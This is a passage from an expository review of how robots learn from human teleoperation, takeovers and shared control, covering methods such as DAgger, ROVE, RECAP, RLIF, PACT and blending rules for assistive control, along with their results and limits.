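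Each operator made three attempts, with no warm-up and instructions to succeed as often as possible. Each attempt at folding a flat T-shirt was scored out of six, with three points for the folds and three for the quality of the result, and only a six counted as success. π0.7 started from the same position, with the same time limit and scoring, and it had no folding data from the UR5e arms either. A second model gave it generated pictures of what each next stage should look like.

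| | Share of points earned | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced operators | 90.9% | 80.6% |
| π0.7 | 85.6% | 80% |

This is strong evidence that a policy can transfer a delicate skill to a new robot about as well as experts can on their first attempts. Operators on the small robot often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but on the larger arms π0.7 instead grasped from straight above, which suited those arms better.

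The result does not show that π0.7 folds shirts as well as a practised operator of the UR5e, since three attempts leave little time to learn an arm's quirks. Nor does it compare speed, which the operators had no instruction to maximise. The sample is also small. An 80 per cent success rate in 30 attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 63 to 90 per cent, so the near-tie could hide a sizeable difference in either direction. (No whole number of successes in 30 attempts gives 80.6 per cent, so the paper may have used a slightly different count.)

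The model still needs teleoperators, since much of its folding ability came from people who had operated the small robot. But a company can collect demonstrations on a robot that is easy to control and use them on one that is harder to control.

### Teleoperation as a job

Collecting those demonstrations has become an industry. The Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, an operator who can spend eight hours a day making robot arms pour the same cup of coffee. He empties the mug back into the pot by hand and starts again, hundreds of times. He varies the mug's position and the objects around it, and says the work takes more thought than people expect.

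The Beijing teleoperator whom TMTPost interviewed works from 9.30 to 6.30, with 15 minutes' rest after every 45 minutes. An afternoon is enough for 200 recordings of a simple task, but a hard one can take a week. Stuffing a soft pillow into its case is especially slow. Holding both arms up is tiring, and a loose cable or poor connection can ruin a recording. The manager of another Chinese data-collection team said that some people cannot bear the headset for an hour and that some had left because of dizziness. (The 120 yuan in the article's title is a day's pay for work with handheld grippers, without a robot.)

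Encord, the San Francisco company that employs Flores, charges clients up to $1,000 an hour for data. Operators appear to earn far less. Compton (2026), in *San Francisco startup offered $20 an hour to walk robot dogs*, describes a start-up's offer of $20 an hour to steer four-legged robots through the streets. The companies and the work differ, but the gap suggests that wages are a small part of the price. Each hour of data also requires a robot, maintenance and someone to reset the scene. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, calls expense probably the biggest drawback of teleoperation and understands that only a fraction of the recordings are useful for training.

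ABC-130K has the longest stated duration of any real-robot dataset in the survey by Ye and colleagues, at 3,591 hours. At Encord's top price, that much data would cost about $3.6 million. Companies are already looking for cheaper labour. According to the Miami Herald, Tutor Intelligence, a Massachusetts company, has a 100-robot facility with operators in Mexico, the Philippines and Boston. In June 2026, an operator in Mexico cleaned a home in San Francisco by remotely controlling a humanoid robot.

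A less obvious drawback of selecting only clean recordings is that it removes examples of how to recover from mistakes. When Flores spills the coffee, he deletes the attempt. That keeps the spill out of the training data, but a policy trained on the remaining recordings has little to copy when its own pouring goes wrong.

### The case for full control

Despite these drawbacks, teleoperation gives the operator authority that other channels do not. The operator can abandon the plan, try an odd grasp or stop, without relying on a policy to carry out the change. This is valuable when the task is new or the goal becomes clear only along the way. For example, a carer who helps someone out of bed through a robot can respond to a wince, even if no one thought to account for wincing in the robot's objective.

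Responsibility is also easier to assign. If the robot breaks a glass, investigators can compare the operator's commands with the robot's movements to see whether the person or the equipment was at fault. This is harder to tell when software chooses the elbow's path or moves the base, as in Tao and colleagues' system, but nobody has to work out why a learned policy produced a movement.

Experts can get nearly perfect results on simple tasks that suit the robot. Someone who records 200 usable attempts in an afternoon cannot be failing very often. But whether a task is simple depends on the interface, and Flores still often spills the coffee after hundreds of pours.

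Direct teleoperation occupies one person for as long as the robot works, which makes it expensive for routine jobs. Encord's co-founder Ulrik Hansen expects operators of deployed robots to step in only when something goes wrong.

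## What can a system learn from interventions, even clumsy ones?

Clean demonstrations rarely show how to recover when something goes wrong. An operator who watches the robot and takes over at those moments can show those recoveries, usually in less time than full teleoperation would take. What the system learns depends on how it interprets the takeover.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a policy trained on demonstrations picks a wrong action at one step in 100, and the task lasts 100 steps. The first mistake may take the robot somewhere no demonstrator went, and every later step may then go wrong too. In that case an average of 37 steps go wrong, compared with about one if mistakes didn't affect later steps. Doubling the task to 200 steps roughly triples the average, to 114.

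*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general result. Each step receives a penalty between 0 and 1, depending on how badly it goes. If the policy departs from the expert's choice with probability *ε* in the situations that the expert reaches, its expected total penalty over *T* steps exceeds the expert's by at most *T*²*ε*. With *T* = 100 and *ε* = 0.01, this limit is 100, the same as receiving the maximum penalty at every step. No better limit holds in general, because in some tasks the extra penalty grows with the square of the number of steps.

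Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects the expert's advice in the situations that the policy itself reaches:

1. Train a policy on demonstrations.
2. Run it and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each one.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything and repeat from step 2.

After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about *uTε*, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If that is the equivalent of one bad step, the limit in the example falls from 100 to 1; if it is five, the limit is 5. But if the slice of bread falls on the floor and the attempt is lost, *u* can be as large as 100 and the limit is 100 again, so DAgger's advantage depends on errors being recoverable.

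The two limits also use different error rates. In DAgger's limit, *ε* is the error rate in the situations that the policies reached during training, including awkward ones that no demonstrator would have got into. Choosing correctly 99 times in 100 may be much harder there than along an expert's path.

### Taking over instead of labelling

DAgger collects advice from a person who is not controlling the robot. At the toaster, the operator would have to move their arms as if rescuing the slice while the robot carried on dropping it. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that people need to see the effects of their actions to act well. At each step, DAgger can also carry out the expert's action with some probability and the policy's otherwise, but the robot then seems to the expert to respond with a lag. Pilots who sense that they have lost some control often overcorrect,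 and repeated overcorrections can make the aircraft oscillate.

In human-gated DAgger, the policy runs until the person judges that it has entered an unsafe situation. The person then takes full control, steers back to safety and returns control to the policy. The system adds only the person's actions during these takeovers to its training data.

Kelly and colleagues compared the methods on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Each method started from the same policy, trained on 10,000 steps of human driving, and added about 2,000 steps in each of five rounds. In simulation, human-gated DAgger learned faster and more steadily. Ordinary DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the coin gave the policy control more often. They then tested the policies in a real car with simulated obstacles. The policy trained only on ordinary driving left the road six times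 and had one collision. The DAgger policy left the road once and had one collision, and the human-gated DAgger policy did neither. The result is promising but not conclusive, because the test used only five obstacle layouts.

The timing of the takeovers also helped identify dangerous situations. The policy consisted of several neural networks, and the researchers measured how much the networks disagreed at each takeover. They used the average over the last quarter of takeovers as a danger threshold. In simulation, the trained policy had about 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started in situations where disagreement was above the threshold as when it started in situations where it was below.

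Both versions of DAgger implicitly assume that the person acts expertly. The guarantee limits how much worse the policy can be than the person, so it is of little use if the person is bad at the task. Human-gated DAgger needs someone who can act well from a bad starting position, which may be harder than doing the task from the beginning.

Suppose the slice starts to tilt at step 180 of an attempt. The operator takes over at step 200, fumbles until step 230 and gets the bread into the slot at step 300. A system could interpret this takeover in at least four ways:

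| Interpretation | Lesson from this attempt | Misleading if |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Copy steps 201 to 300 | The operator fumbles |
| Experience of mixed quality | Favour the steps that improved the outlook | The system misjudges the outlook |
| Warning | Avoid whatever led to step 200 | The timing reflects habit or inattention |
| Comparison | Prefer the operator's movement to the one it replaced | The policy's movement would have been better |

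### When imitation makes the policy worse

The humanoid in *ROVE* is a hard test of the expert premise, because even skilled operators fumble at the start of a takeover. *ROVE* ran human-gated DAgger on it, treating every human action during a takeover as a good example. On both the toaster task and a whiteboard-erasing task, the resulting policy did worse than one trained only on demonstrations, even though the extra data came from exactly the situations where the robot needed help. The policy also hesitated often, as the operators had.

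*ROVE* instead divides each takeover into an adaptation stage, in which the operator gets used to the robot's pose, and a recovery stage, which begins once they are making steady progress. The 500-point takeover penalty falls between the two stages, at step 230 in the toaster example. From step 200, the score still to come is about −600 (−100 for the remaining steps and −500 for the penalty). From just after step 230, it is about −70. The policy's error and the operator's fumbling therefore both score low, and the recovery scores high. If the penalty fell at step 200, the fumbling would come after it and score about −100, almost as high as a clean success.

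When the researchers tried this earlier placement on the whiteboard task, with the other settings unchanged, the success rate fell from 65 to 50 per cent. The difference is only three trials in 20, but it is in the direction that the scoring predicts.

*ROVE* next trains a value function on this mixed data. An ordinary value function estimates the average outcome, which is low when many recordings show poor attempts. *ROVE* makes the estimate optimistic by giving a weight of 0.7 to outcomes better than the estimate and 0.3 to those that are worse. If the slice is slipping and half of the attempts from there end with a score of −100 and half with −600, the average is −350, while the optimistic estimate is −250. This moves the estimate towards what a good recovery could achieve, but a lucky recovery raises it as much as a skilful one.

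The researchers also trained the value function on videos of people doing the tasks with their own hands. There were 180 videos per task, and half showed failures. The videos contain no robot commands, so a policy could not copy them directly, but they show what progress and recovery look like.

The value function then gives each stretch of 16 steps an advantage, which measures how much the stretch improved matters:

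advantage = points scored during the stretch + value afterwards − value before.

If the operator regains the grip and the value rises from −350 to −250, the advantage is −16 + 100 = 84. If they only fumble and the value stays at −350, the advantage is −16. *ROVE* labels the top 30 per cent of stretches as good and the rest as bad, and trains the policy on all of them with their labels. When the robot runs, the software gives the policy the good label and steers away from what the policy would do under the bad one.

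Over three rounds of practice and takeovers, the success rate rose from 45 to 80 per cent on the whiteboard task and from 56.7 to 86.7 per cent on the toaster task. The exact sizes of these gains are uncertain because each policy had only 20 whiteboard trials or 30 toaster trials. Each round added 69 to 104 attempts to an initial set of about 220 demonstrations per task. The operator was in control for about a quarter of the time in the new whiteboard attempts and less than 5 per cent of the time in the toaster attempts. Even brief takeovers can therefore be useful if the system also learns from what happens around them.

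### Combining corrections with practice

*ROVE* borrows the idea of labelled advantages from RECAP, a method that Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, developed at Physical Intelligence. They trained a vision-language-action model to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Each round of RECAP has three stages:

1. The robot attempts the task, sometimes with an operator who can take over, and people mark each attempt as a success or failure.
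2. The researchers train a value function on all the data so far to predict how many steps remain until success, with a very low value for failure.
3. They retrain the policy with the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" attached to each action, and normally run it with the positive label.

This is called advantage conditioning. As with the quality labels in π0.7, the policy can learn from bad actions without copying them. During the practice rounds, the researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40 per cent of the actions in the robot's own attempts count as positive.

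RECAP makes an exception for human corrections, labelling them all positive whatever the value function estimates. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always correct well. That assumption is safer on their robot than on a humanoid, because their robot has two six-joint arms with simple grippers. The method in *ROVE* had a higher average success rate than a version of RECAP that labelled every human action in the recovery stage as positive. But the two methods also trained their value functions differently, so the labels may explain only part of the gap.

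The mix of practice and correction in RECAP varied by task:

| Task | Attempts without takeovers | Attempts with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None |
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 |
| Espresso | 414 | 429 |
| Box assembly | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds |

On varied laundry and espresso, the robot completed more than twice as many tasks per hour after this training as it had after demonstrations, and failed about half as often. Success rates reached roughly 90 per cent or more on everything except varied laundry. On box assembly, tasks completed per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight.

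These results do not show how much the corrections contributed, because the robot was practising at the same time. The clearest evidence that practice alone can help comes from the T-shirt task, where the robot completed about 50 per cent more tasks per hour after two rounds without any corrections. Amin and colleagues left corrections out because the policy was hard to correct when it was already nearly as fast as the people who had supplied its demonstrations.

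Another experiment targeted a single fault, folding a shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds, the policy succeeded 97 per cent of the time under a strict standard. According to the main text, this result came from reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) without any intervention data. But the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for this experiment, so the result is weak evidence for what practice alone can achieve.

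Amin and colleagues believe that corrections are useful mainly for fixing large mistakes and for showing the robot solutions it would not find by itself. They expect corrections to do little for subtle qualities such as speed, because taking over disrupts the task and even experts vary in how well they do it. An operator who sees the robot reach for a shirt slightly too slowly has little reason to interrupt, since interrupting would probably take more time than it saved. But a reward that subtracts a point for every step favours quicker attempts without anyone having to point them out.

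An earlier system, HIL-SERL, shows how far the combination can go on short, precise tasks. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. Training usually starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and a classifier uses camera images to give a reward only when the task is complete. The robot then practises, and an operator takes over with a SpaceMouse when needed. The system learns a value for each action in each situation and changes the policy to favour high-value actions. A correction can therefore lead the robot to a success it would not have reached, and later practice can find a better route to it.

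After one to two and a half hours of training on the real robot, HIL-SERL succeeded almost every time on most of its tasks, which included fitting a timing belt and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Its success rate was on average twice that of imitation learning on the same amount of human data, and it was 1.8 times as fast. This is strong evidence that a policy can improve on its operator's technique, but the method requires a goal that a classifier can recognise.

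### Learning from when someone takes over

Some people can see that a robot is in trouble but cannot rescue it. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this case and gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment, when it would be better to learn not to get so close.

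RLIF gives a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step. It needs neither a task reward nor a success detector. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to avoid takeovers. If future penalties are discounted by 10 per cent per step, a takeover ten steps away still counts as about −0.35, so training favours changing course well before the danger point. The person's actions during the takeover stay in the training data, but the method does not assume they are good.

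Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated operators whose ability to act was separate from their ability to judge. One program performed the takeovers and another decided when they should happen. The judging program usually intervened if the acting program's next move looked better than the policy's by some margin, but did the opposite 5 per cent of the time. The table shows the results with the weakest operators, where 100 is the score of a reference expert:

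| Simulated task | Operator's own score | RLIF | RLIF with randomly timed takeovers | Human-gated DAgger | Imitation without takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 54 |
| Walking on two legs | About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 44 |
| Hopping on one leg | About 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 65 |

With a judge who knew when to step in, the policy learned to walk from an operator who could barely walk. Human-gated DAgger did worse than imitation without takeovers on all three tasks, as it had on the humanoid. RLIF scored poorly when interventions were timed at random, so most of its benefit came from the judgement about when to intervene. Less accurate judges also produced worse policies.

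The paper's theory explains why judgement can matter more than skill. Let the shortfall of any behaviour be the gap between its value and the best possible value. Under the paper's assumptions about when people intervene,

RLIF's shortfall ≤ the smaller of (the operator's shortfall, the standard's shortfall) + *δε* / (1 − *γ*).

The "standard" is the behaviour the person has in mind when judging the robot. In the last term, *δ* is how much worse than the standard an action must be before the person steps in, *ε* is how often the policy departs from what they would do or want, and *γ* is the factor by which each step of delay shrinks future rewards. Suppose the best possible value is 100, and the operator can achieve only 40 but judges the robot by a standard worth 90. RLIF's shortfall is at most 10 plus the last term. DAgger's limit is 60 plus that term, because it depends only on what the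 operator can do. These are upper limits, so the actual shortfalls may be smaller.

Luo and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot arm. After six rounds, which took 20 minutes, the arm could insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in every trial. After seven rounds, it could unfold a cloth 95 per cent of the time. These results suggest that the timing of real takeovers can give a robot enough information to learn such tasks. However, the person taking over was an expert user, so the tests do not show whether a poor operator would suffice.

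Another weakness of the method is that a robot that stands still and never prompts a takeover gets the best possible score, 0. The operator therefore has to take over when the robot is idle as well as when it is in danger, and people who think of takeovers as a safety measure may not do that. The timing of takeovers also depends on the operator's habits. A nervous operator may take over whenever the hand moves quickly, which teaches the policy to move slowly. Late or missed takeovers make the signal even less reliable.

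*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* trains a system to predict whether the operator will take over at the next step, and discourages the policy from actions that make a takeover likely. The researchers kept this prediction out of the reward because it describes what the operator tends to do rather than what the task requires. On five tasks with a 16-joint robot hand, the system had success rates of 85 to 100 per cent, compared with 60 to 83 per cent for a version without the predictive model. That model also predicted movement, rewards and the end of each attempt, so the gain can't be attributed to predicting takeovers alone. The study used one operator, who followed a fixed rule and took over only when the hand was about to drop the object or leave its workspace. Predictions would probably be less reliable with several operators who had different habits.

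### Treating a correction as a comparison

A clumsy correction may still be better than what the robot was about to do. Several recent methods assume only that it is better, and treat the correction as a preference for the person's movement over the robot's planned one.

Such preferences can help work out which actions deserve credit. In HIL-SERL, success earns a reward of 1, and the value function assigns some of that credit to earlier actions. If the credit shrinks by 1 per cent per step, an action 100 steps before success can get about 0.37. In the toaster example, the policy's mistake just before step 200 could get this much because the operator later rescued the attempt. In principle, the value function estimates the reward expected if the policy itself chose the next actions, which should limit the undeserved credit. But while its estimates are rough, it may give the policy's action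 a high value because the operator's action from the same situation led to success.

Liu, Liu and colleagues developed a remedy called PACT in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026). They first train a small network on 20 demonstrations to estimate how far along the task is. When progress falls before a takeover, PACT marks that stretch as suspect. It then compares the estimated values of the operator's action and the policy's at the moment of takeover. If the policy's is higher, the estimates contradict the operator's choice, so PACT lowers the values of the suspect actions, with the largest reduction at the end of the stretch. It also pulls the policy towards the operator's action and away from the one it replaced.

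Across five tasks on a real six-joint arm, the average success rate was 82.5 per cent with PACT and 58 per cent with HIL-SERL. The operator controlled 32 per cent of training steps with PACT, compared with 47 per cent with HIL-SERL, and training took an average of 63 minutes, compared with 81. The biggest difference was on an assembly task, where the success rate was 62.5 per cent with PACT and 10 per cent with HIL-SERL. HIL-SERL did much worse here than in its original study, although that study used a different robot and different tasks. PACT's advantage might therefore be smaller over a better-tuned version of HIL-SERL.

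PACT treats the operator's first action after taking over as preferable to the policy's. That action may well be an improvement when the operator controls a gripper with a joystick-like device. But operators of the humanoid in *ROVE* often hesitate or pull the hand back when they take over, so the same rule could teach the policy to prefer those clumsy actions.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, infer preferences from what happens both before and after a person takes over from the robot. They use 876 corrections from 120 people supervising a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. For the period after a takeover, the method stretches or compresses the corrected path and the robot's original plan to 30 points each, and assumes that each point on the corrected path is better than its counterpart. For the period before, it assumes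 that each moment was a little worse than the last, since the person eventually decided to step in. The method then fits a value function to these preferences, allowing for some error.

Preferences from after the takeover were particularly good for inferring where the person wanted the object to go. Comparing the paths point by point worked much better than comparing them as wholes, probably because an overall average hides where they differ. Preferences from before the takeover were better for predicting when the next takeover would come, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, against 1.2 for the point-by-point comparisons. A system that used both kinds of preference did well on both tests, including with people whose corrections it had not trained on.

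Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used these preferences to train a robot's policy, so it is not known whether doing so would reduce the need for further corrections. The assumption of steady decline may also be wrong, because a robot can do well until it suddenly slips, and the steps before the slip should not then get a falling score. Wang and Fitzgerald also tried assuming that the value rises to a peak and then drops, but the simpler assumption of steady decline worked better on this data.

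Any preference drawn from a takeover also involves a guess, because nobody sees how the robot's original plan would have ended. In *ROVE*'s toaster task, operators usually waited until the robot had missed the slot three to five times, so it was reasonable to think the robot needed help. An operator who stepped in after the first miss might have replaced a plan that was about to work.

### Keeping the correction small

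A different way to limit the damage from clumsy takeovers is to give the operator less to do. Liu, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-ResRL*, leave the original policy running during an intervention and add a scaled-down version of the operator's command to its action:

movement = policy's action + *λ* × operator's command,

where *λ* is between 0 and 1. The operator does not have to reproduce the whole movement, only to push it in a better direction. A second, smaller policy learns to make such adjustments by itself, using both the operator's corrections and a reward for success. The original policy never changes, so the method can work with different kinds of robot model.

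Liu and colleagues report average success rates above 95 per cent on an industrial arm after an hour and a half of training. Operators also marked each attempt as a success or failure, because the main camera could not always show whether a plug was fully in its socket.

Small adjustments suit a policy that is nearly right. But suppose the policy is about to move the gripper 10 millimetres to the left, the operator pushes 8 millimetres to the right, and *λ* scales that push by 0.5. The gripper still moves 6 millimetres to the left. Scaling the operator's input reduces the effect of their mistakes, but also makes it harder for them to correct a policy that is badly wrong.

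## How can a person's commands be blended with the system's own?

*HiL-ResRL* lets a person and a policy control the same movement by adding a scaled-down command to the policy's action. A more common approach is to take a weighted average of the two:

executed action = *α* × system's action + (1 − *α*) × operator's action.

The weight *α* lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the system acts alone, and at 0 the operator has full control. If the policy commands the gripper to move 10 millimetres to the left and the operator commands it to move 8 millimetres to the right, the gripper moves 1 millimetre to the left when *α* is 0.5.

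Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, introduced a way of describing assistance as blending and showed that some earlier techniques fitted it. The robot predicts what the person is trying to do, then mixes its own action with the person's. A user study led them to conclude that no single weight for the robot's action suits every case, and that the weight should depend on how confident the robot is in itself and in the person, and even on who the person is.

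### Rules for setting the weight

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, tested three much simpler rules on a robot arm. SAPS stands for Shared Autonomy for Policy Steering. The operator holds a gamepad while a vision-language-action model called π0.5 runs the arm, and the blending happens after the model has produced its action, so the model needs no retraining. The rules apply whenever the operator moves a stick:

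- Takeover sets *α* to 0, so the operator's command replaces the policy's.
- Equal blending sets *α* to 0.5.
- The agreement rule sets *α* = 1 / (1 + exp(−6 cos *θ*)), where *θ* is the angle between the two commands.

Under the agreement rule, the system gets 99.75 per cent of the weight when its command and the operator's point the same way, 50 per cent when they are perpendicular and 0.25 per cent when they are opposed. The weight depends only on direction, so an operator who wants the same movement at half the speed has almost no effect.

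If the operator gives no input, all three rules set *α* to 1. Without this exception, a resting joystick would count as a command to stand still, and equal blending would halve the robot's speed. The gripper also needs separate treatment, because averaging "open" and "closed" would leave it half open, and it might drop what it holds. In SAPS, the operator can open or close the gripper at any time, and on the real robot the policy cannot reverse that change for five seconds.

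Another possible signal is how hard the operator pushes. *Earth to Moon Bilateral Teleoperation for Lunar Assembly* (Dinc, Heidersberger et al., 2026) describes an arm that carries out learned assembly skills while a distant operator watches. The operator's share of control rises smoothly with the size of their input, so a slight push adjusts the movement and a strong one takes it over. The gradual change avoids the sudden jump that can make a robot hand drop a tool when control switches. But signals take at least about three seconds to travel to the Moon and back, and the arm keeps moving during that time, so each correction responds to a position the arm has already left.

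### When two safe paths make an unsafe one

Suppose a jar stands between the gripper and the toaster, and the operator steers left of it while the policy steers right. Both paths are safe, but an equal blend cancels the sideways movements and sends the gripper straight into the jar.

The agreement rule avoids this only at some angles. The table assumes that both commands have the same speed and turn equally far from straight ahead.

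| Turn by each | Angle between commands | Equal blend | System's weight under the agreement rule | Agreement rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 40° | Into the jar | 99% | Right of the jar |
| 45° | 90° | Into the jar | 50% | Into the jar |
| 70° | 140° | Into the jar, slowly | 1% | Left of the jar |
| 90° | 180° | No movement | 0.25% | Left of the jar |

When the operator and the policy both turn gently, the rule treats their commands as nearly the same and follows the policy, even though the operator has clearly chosen the other side. The rule also compares movement and rotation together. If both commands at 45° include an equally large twist of the wrist in the same direction, the angle between them shrinks from 90° to 60° and the system's weight rises from 50 to 95 per cent. The operator then loses the decision about which side to pass because of a twist that has nothing to do with it.

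Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that both equal blending and the agreement rule can run objects into obstacles in this way. Under the agreement rule, users who notice in time can back the robot out by pushing directly against the policy's movement, which gives them almost full control.

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, argues that averaging itself is at fault. He focuses mainly on vehicles, such as powered wheelchairs, that carry their operator through a crowd. He proposes a probability model of the likely paths of the operator, the robot and the people around them. The robot takes the path that does best overall on safety, efficiency and "agreeability", which is how closely the path matches what the operator seems to want.

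Linear blending is a special case of this model. It follows if the system takes the operator's command literally and its own good plans form a single bell curve. Averaging the two then makes sense. Around an obstacle, however, the good plans form separate clusters, and averaging plans from different clusters can cause a collision.

The jar shows the difference. Suppose the policy's best plan passes 10 centimetres to the right of the jar's centre and has a probability of 0.6. A second plan passes 8 centimetres to the left and has a probability of 0.4. The operator aims 10 centimetres to the left. Equal blending averages the operator's path with the policy's best plan and hits the jar. Trautman's approach keeps both plans and multiplies each one's probability by a factor that shrinks with its distance from the operator's path. If that factor is exp(−distance² / 50), the scores are

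- right: 0.6 × exp(−20² / 50) ≈ 0.0002;
- left: 0.4 × exp(−2² / 50) ≈ 0.37.

The left-hand plan wins easily, and the gripper passes on the side that the operator chose, without anyone having to pick a value for *α*. With linear blending in this case, similar weights would cause a collision, a high weight for the system would override the operator's safe decision, and a high weight for the operator would provide no help.

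Trautman also proves that linear blending is in general not optimal when either party's likely paths form more than one cluster, whichever measure of agreeability one uses. But he defines "optimal" by his own probability model, and the paper contains no experiments. According to *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), researchers have since used the framework for wheelchair navigation.

A second criticism, as Trautman points out, is that some systems use the same evidence twice. They guess the operator's goal from a command, plan towards that goal, and then average the plan with the same command. If the guess is wrong, the plan and the command may appear to support each other, when the command is the only evidence for both.

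Another remedy keeps the average but gives the person more weight at decision points, such as an obstacle with a way round on either side. Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021) train a system to do this in *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*. The system detects a decision point when its own preferences over directions have several peaks. At the jar, the operator would choose the side, and the policy's weight could rise again once the gripper was past.

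### What happens when people try it

Zhou and colleagues tested their three rules with 14 able-bodied people of varied experience. In simulation, participants put cups onto plates and objects into drawers. Thirteen of them also used a real arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup, watching through a webcam as a remote operator would. Participants made three attempts at each task with each method and did not know which method was active. The NASA-TLX scores are unweighted.

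| | Policy alone | Teleoperation | Takeover | Equal blending | Agreement rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, simulation | 8.3% | 44.0% | 65.5% | 44.0% | 75.0% |
| Success, real arm | 8.3% | 34.5% | 77.4% | 64.3% | 67.2% |
| Time operator was active, simulation | 0% | 100% | 32.2% | 46.5% | 42.9% |
| Time operator was active, real arm | 0% | 100% | 44.3% | 45.4% | 43.0% |
| NASA-TLX, simulation | – | 49.0 | 32.2 | 53.1 | 31.1 |
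| NASA-TLX, real arm | – | 53.8 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 41.2 |

The results on the real arm are strong evidence for sharing control. The policy alone almost always failed and the operators alone failed about two times in three, but together they usually succeeded because they fail for different reasons. The policy can handle objects but may go for the wrong one or stall in an unfamiliar layout, and the operator can correct either problem with a few pushes. All three shared modes did better than teleoperation by a statistically significant margin, and nobody ranked teleoperation first.

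In simulation, equal blending did no better than teleoperation, and operators found it slightly harder. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because one task required a long movement directly against the policy's. With equal weights, the two commands largely cancel out, so the operator has to keep working against the policy. Takeover and the agreement rule both give the operator control in that situation. Only the agreement rule had a significantly higher success rate than teleoperation in simulation, although takeover came close (p = 0.067).

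The paper's headline reduction in workload, 20.8 per cent in simulation, is an average over all three shared modes, one of which made the work harder. The other two, takeover and the agreement rule, each reduced the workload score by more than a third.

The study does not show that averaging is better than taking turns. Takeover, which involves no averaging, had the highest success rate on the real arm, and the statistical tests compared each mode only with teleoperation. Much of the benefit may come from letting the policy do more than half the work.

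Experts gained less from sharing control. On ten altered simulation tasks, an expert succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time by teleoperation, which left little room for improvement, and between 92.6 and 97.4 per cent of the time with the shared modes. Sharing still saved time and effort. Successful attempts took 11 to 13 seconds on average, compared with 46 by teleoperation, and the expert was active for only 11 to 30 per cent of the steps.

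When the operator was in the same room as a real arm, expert teleoperation succeeded in every attempt at three tasks. The agreement rule had an average success rate of 98.3 per cent. Equal blending averaged 93.3 per cent because it succeeded in only 80 per cent of attempts to close a drawer. The shared modes were significantly faster than teleoperation on only one task, moving a marker off a plate. An expert who can see the robot directly has fewer problems that a policy could solve.

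Sharing control can also help when the policy is already good. In another simulated test, the robot had to complete chains of five kitchen tasks under a tight time limit. The policy alone finished 63 per cent of the chains. With the agreement rule it finished 77 per cent, and the operator was active for only 14 per cent of the steps. Teleoperation finished none within that limit and 47 per cent when given three times as long.

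Zhou and colleagues also worked with a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia, who controlled the arm from home using large joysticks and his remaining shoulder movement. On the real arm, he succeeded as often with shared control as with teleoperation, and his tasks took 15.5 per cent less time. But he gave teleoperation the lowest workload score there, 27.5 compared with 36.7 to 44.2 for the shared modes, and ranked it first in simulation and on the real arm. He had long experience of controlling robots and no training with the shared modes, so practice might have changed his ratings. His preference also fits other evidence that some users would rather keep control than get the best result.

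### Reshaping the command

A system can improve the operator's command instead of averaging it with its own. The lightest version keeps the operator's direction and changes only the speed. *Human-Robot Shared Control for Humanized End-Effector Teleoperation* (Ibrahim, Elhajj and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that slows a robot arm in tight curves, as people slow their hands when they draw. In a curve eight times as tight, the arm moves at half the speed. This made the arm's motion about 34 per cent smoother, measured by how abruptly its motor forces changed. The method assumes that the operator has chosen the right path but followed it at an unnatural pace. The tests replayed recorded commands, so they do not show how an operator would react to the altered speed.

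Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *To the Noise and Back*, correct the direction as well. They use a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise in small steps. They train it on actions from successful expert attempts, with all information about the goal removed. While the operator is in control, the system repeats three steps:

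1. Take the operator's command.
2. Add random noise to it, for some fraction of the model's 50 steps.
3. Remove the noise with the model, which moves the command towards actions that experts took in similar situations.

At the jar, the experts' actions would form one cluster to the left and another to the right, with nothing in between. If the operator's shaky command points slightly left, moderate noise blurs it but preserves some of its direction, and the model usually moves it into the left cluster rather than to the average of the two. With too much noise, the direction is lost and the model may move the command to either side. In a simple test with two goals, nearly full noise sent the robot to each goal about equally often, although the simulated user always wanted the left one.

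The fraction of noise therefore has the same role as *α*, and its best value depends on the task. Yoneda and colleagues used 0.4 for landing a simulated spacecraft and 0.2 for pushing a block. A simulated pilot that often repeated its previous action landed in the right place 75 per cent of the time with this help, compared with 21 per cent without it.

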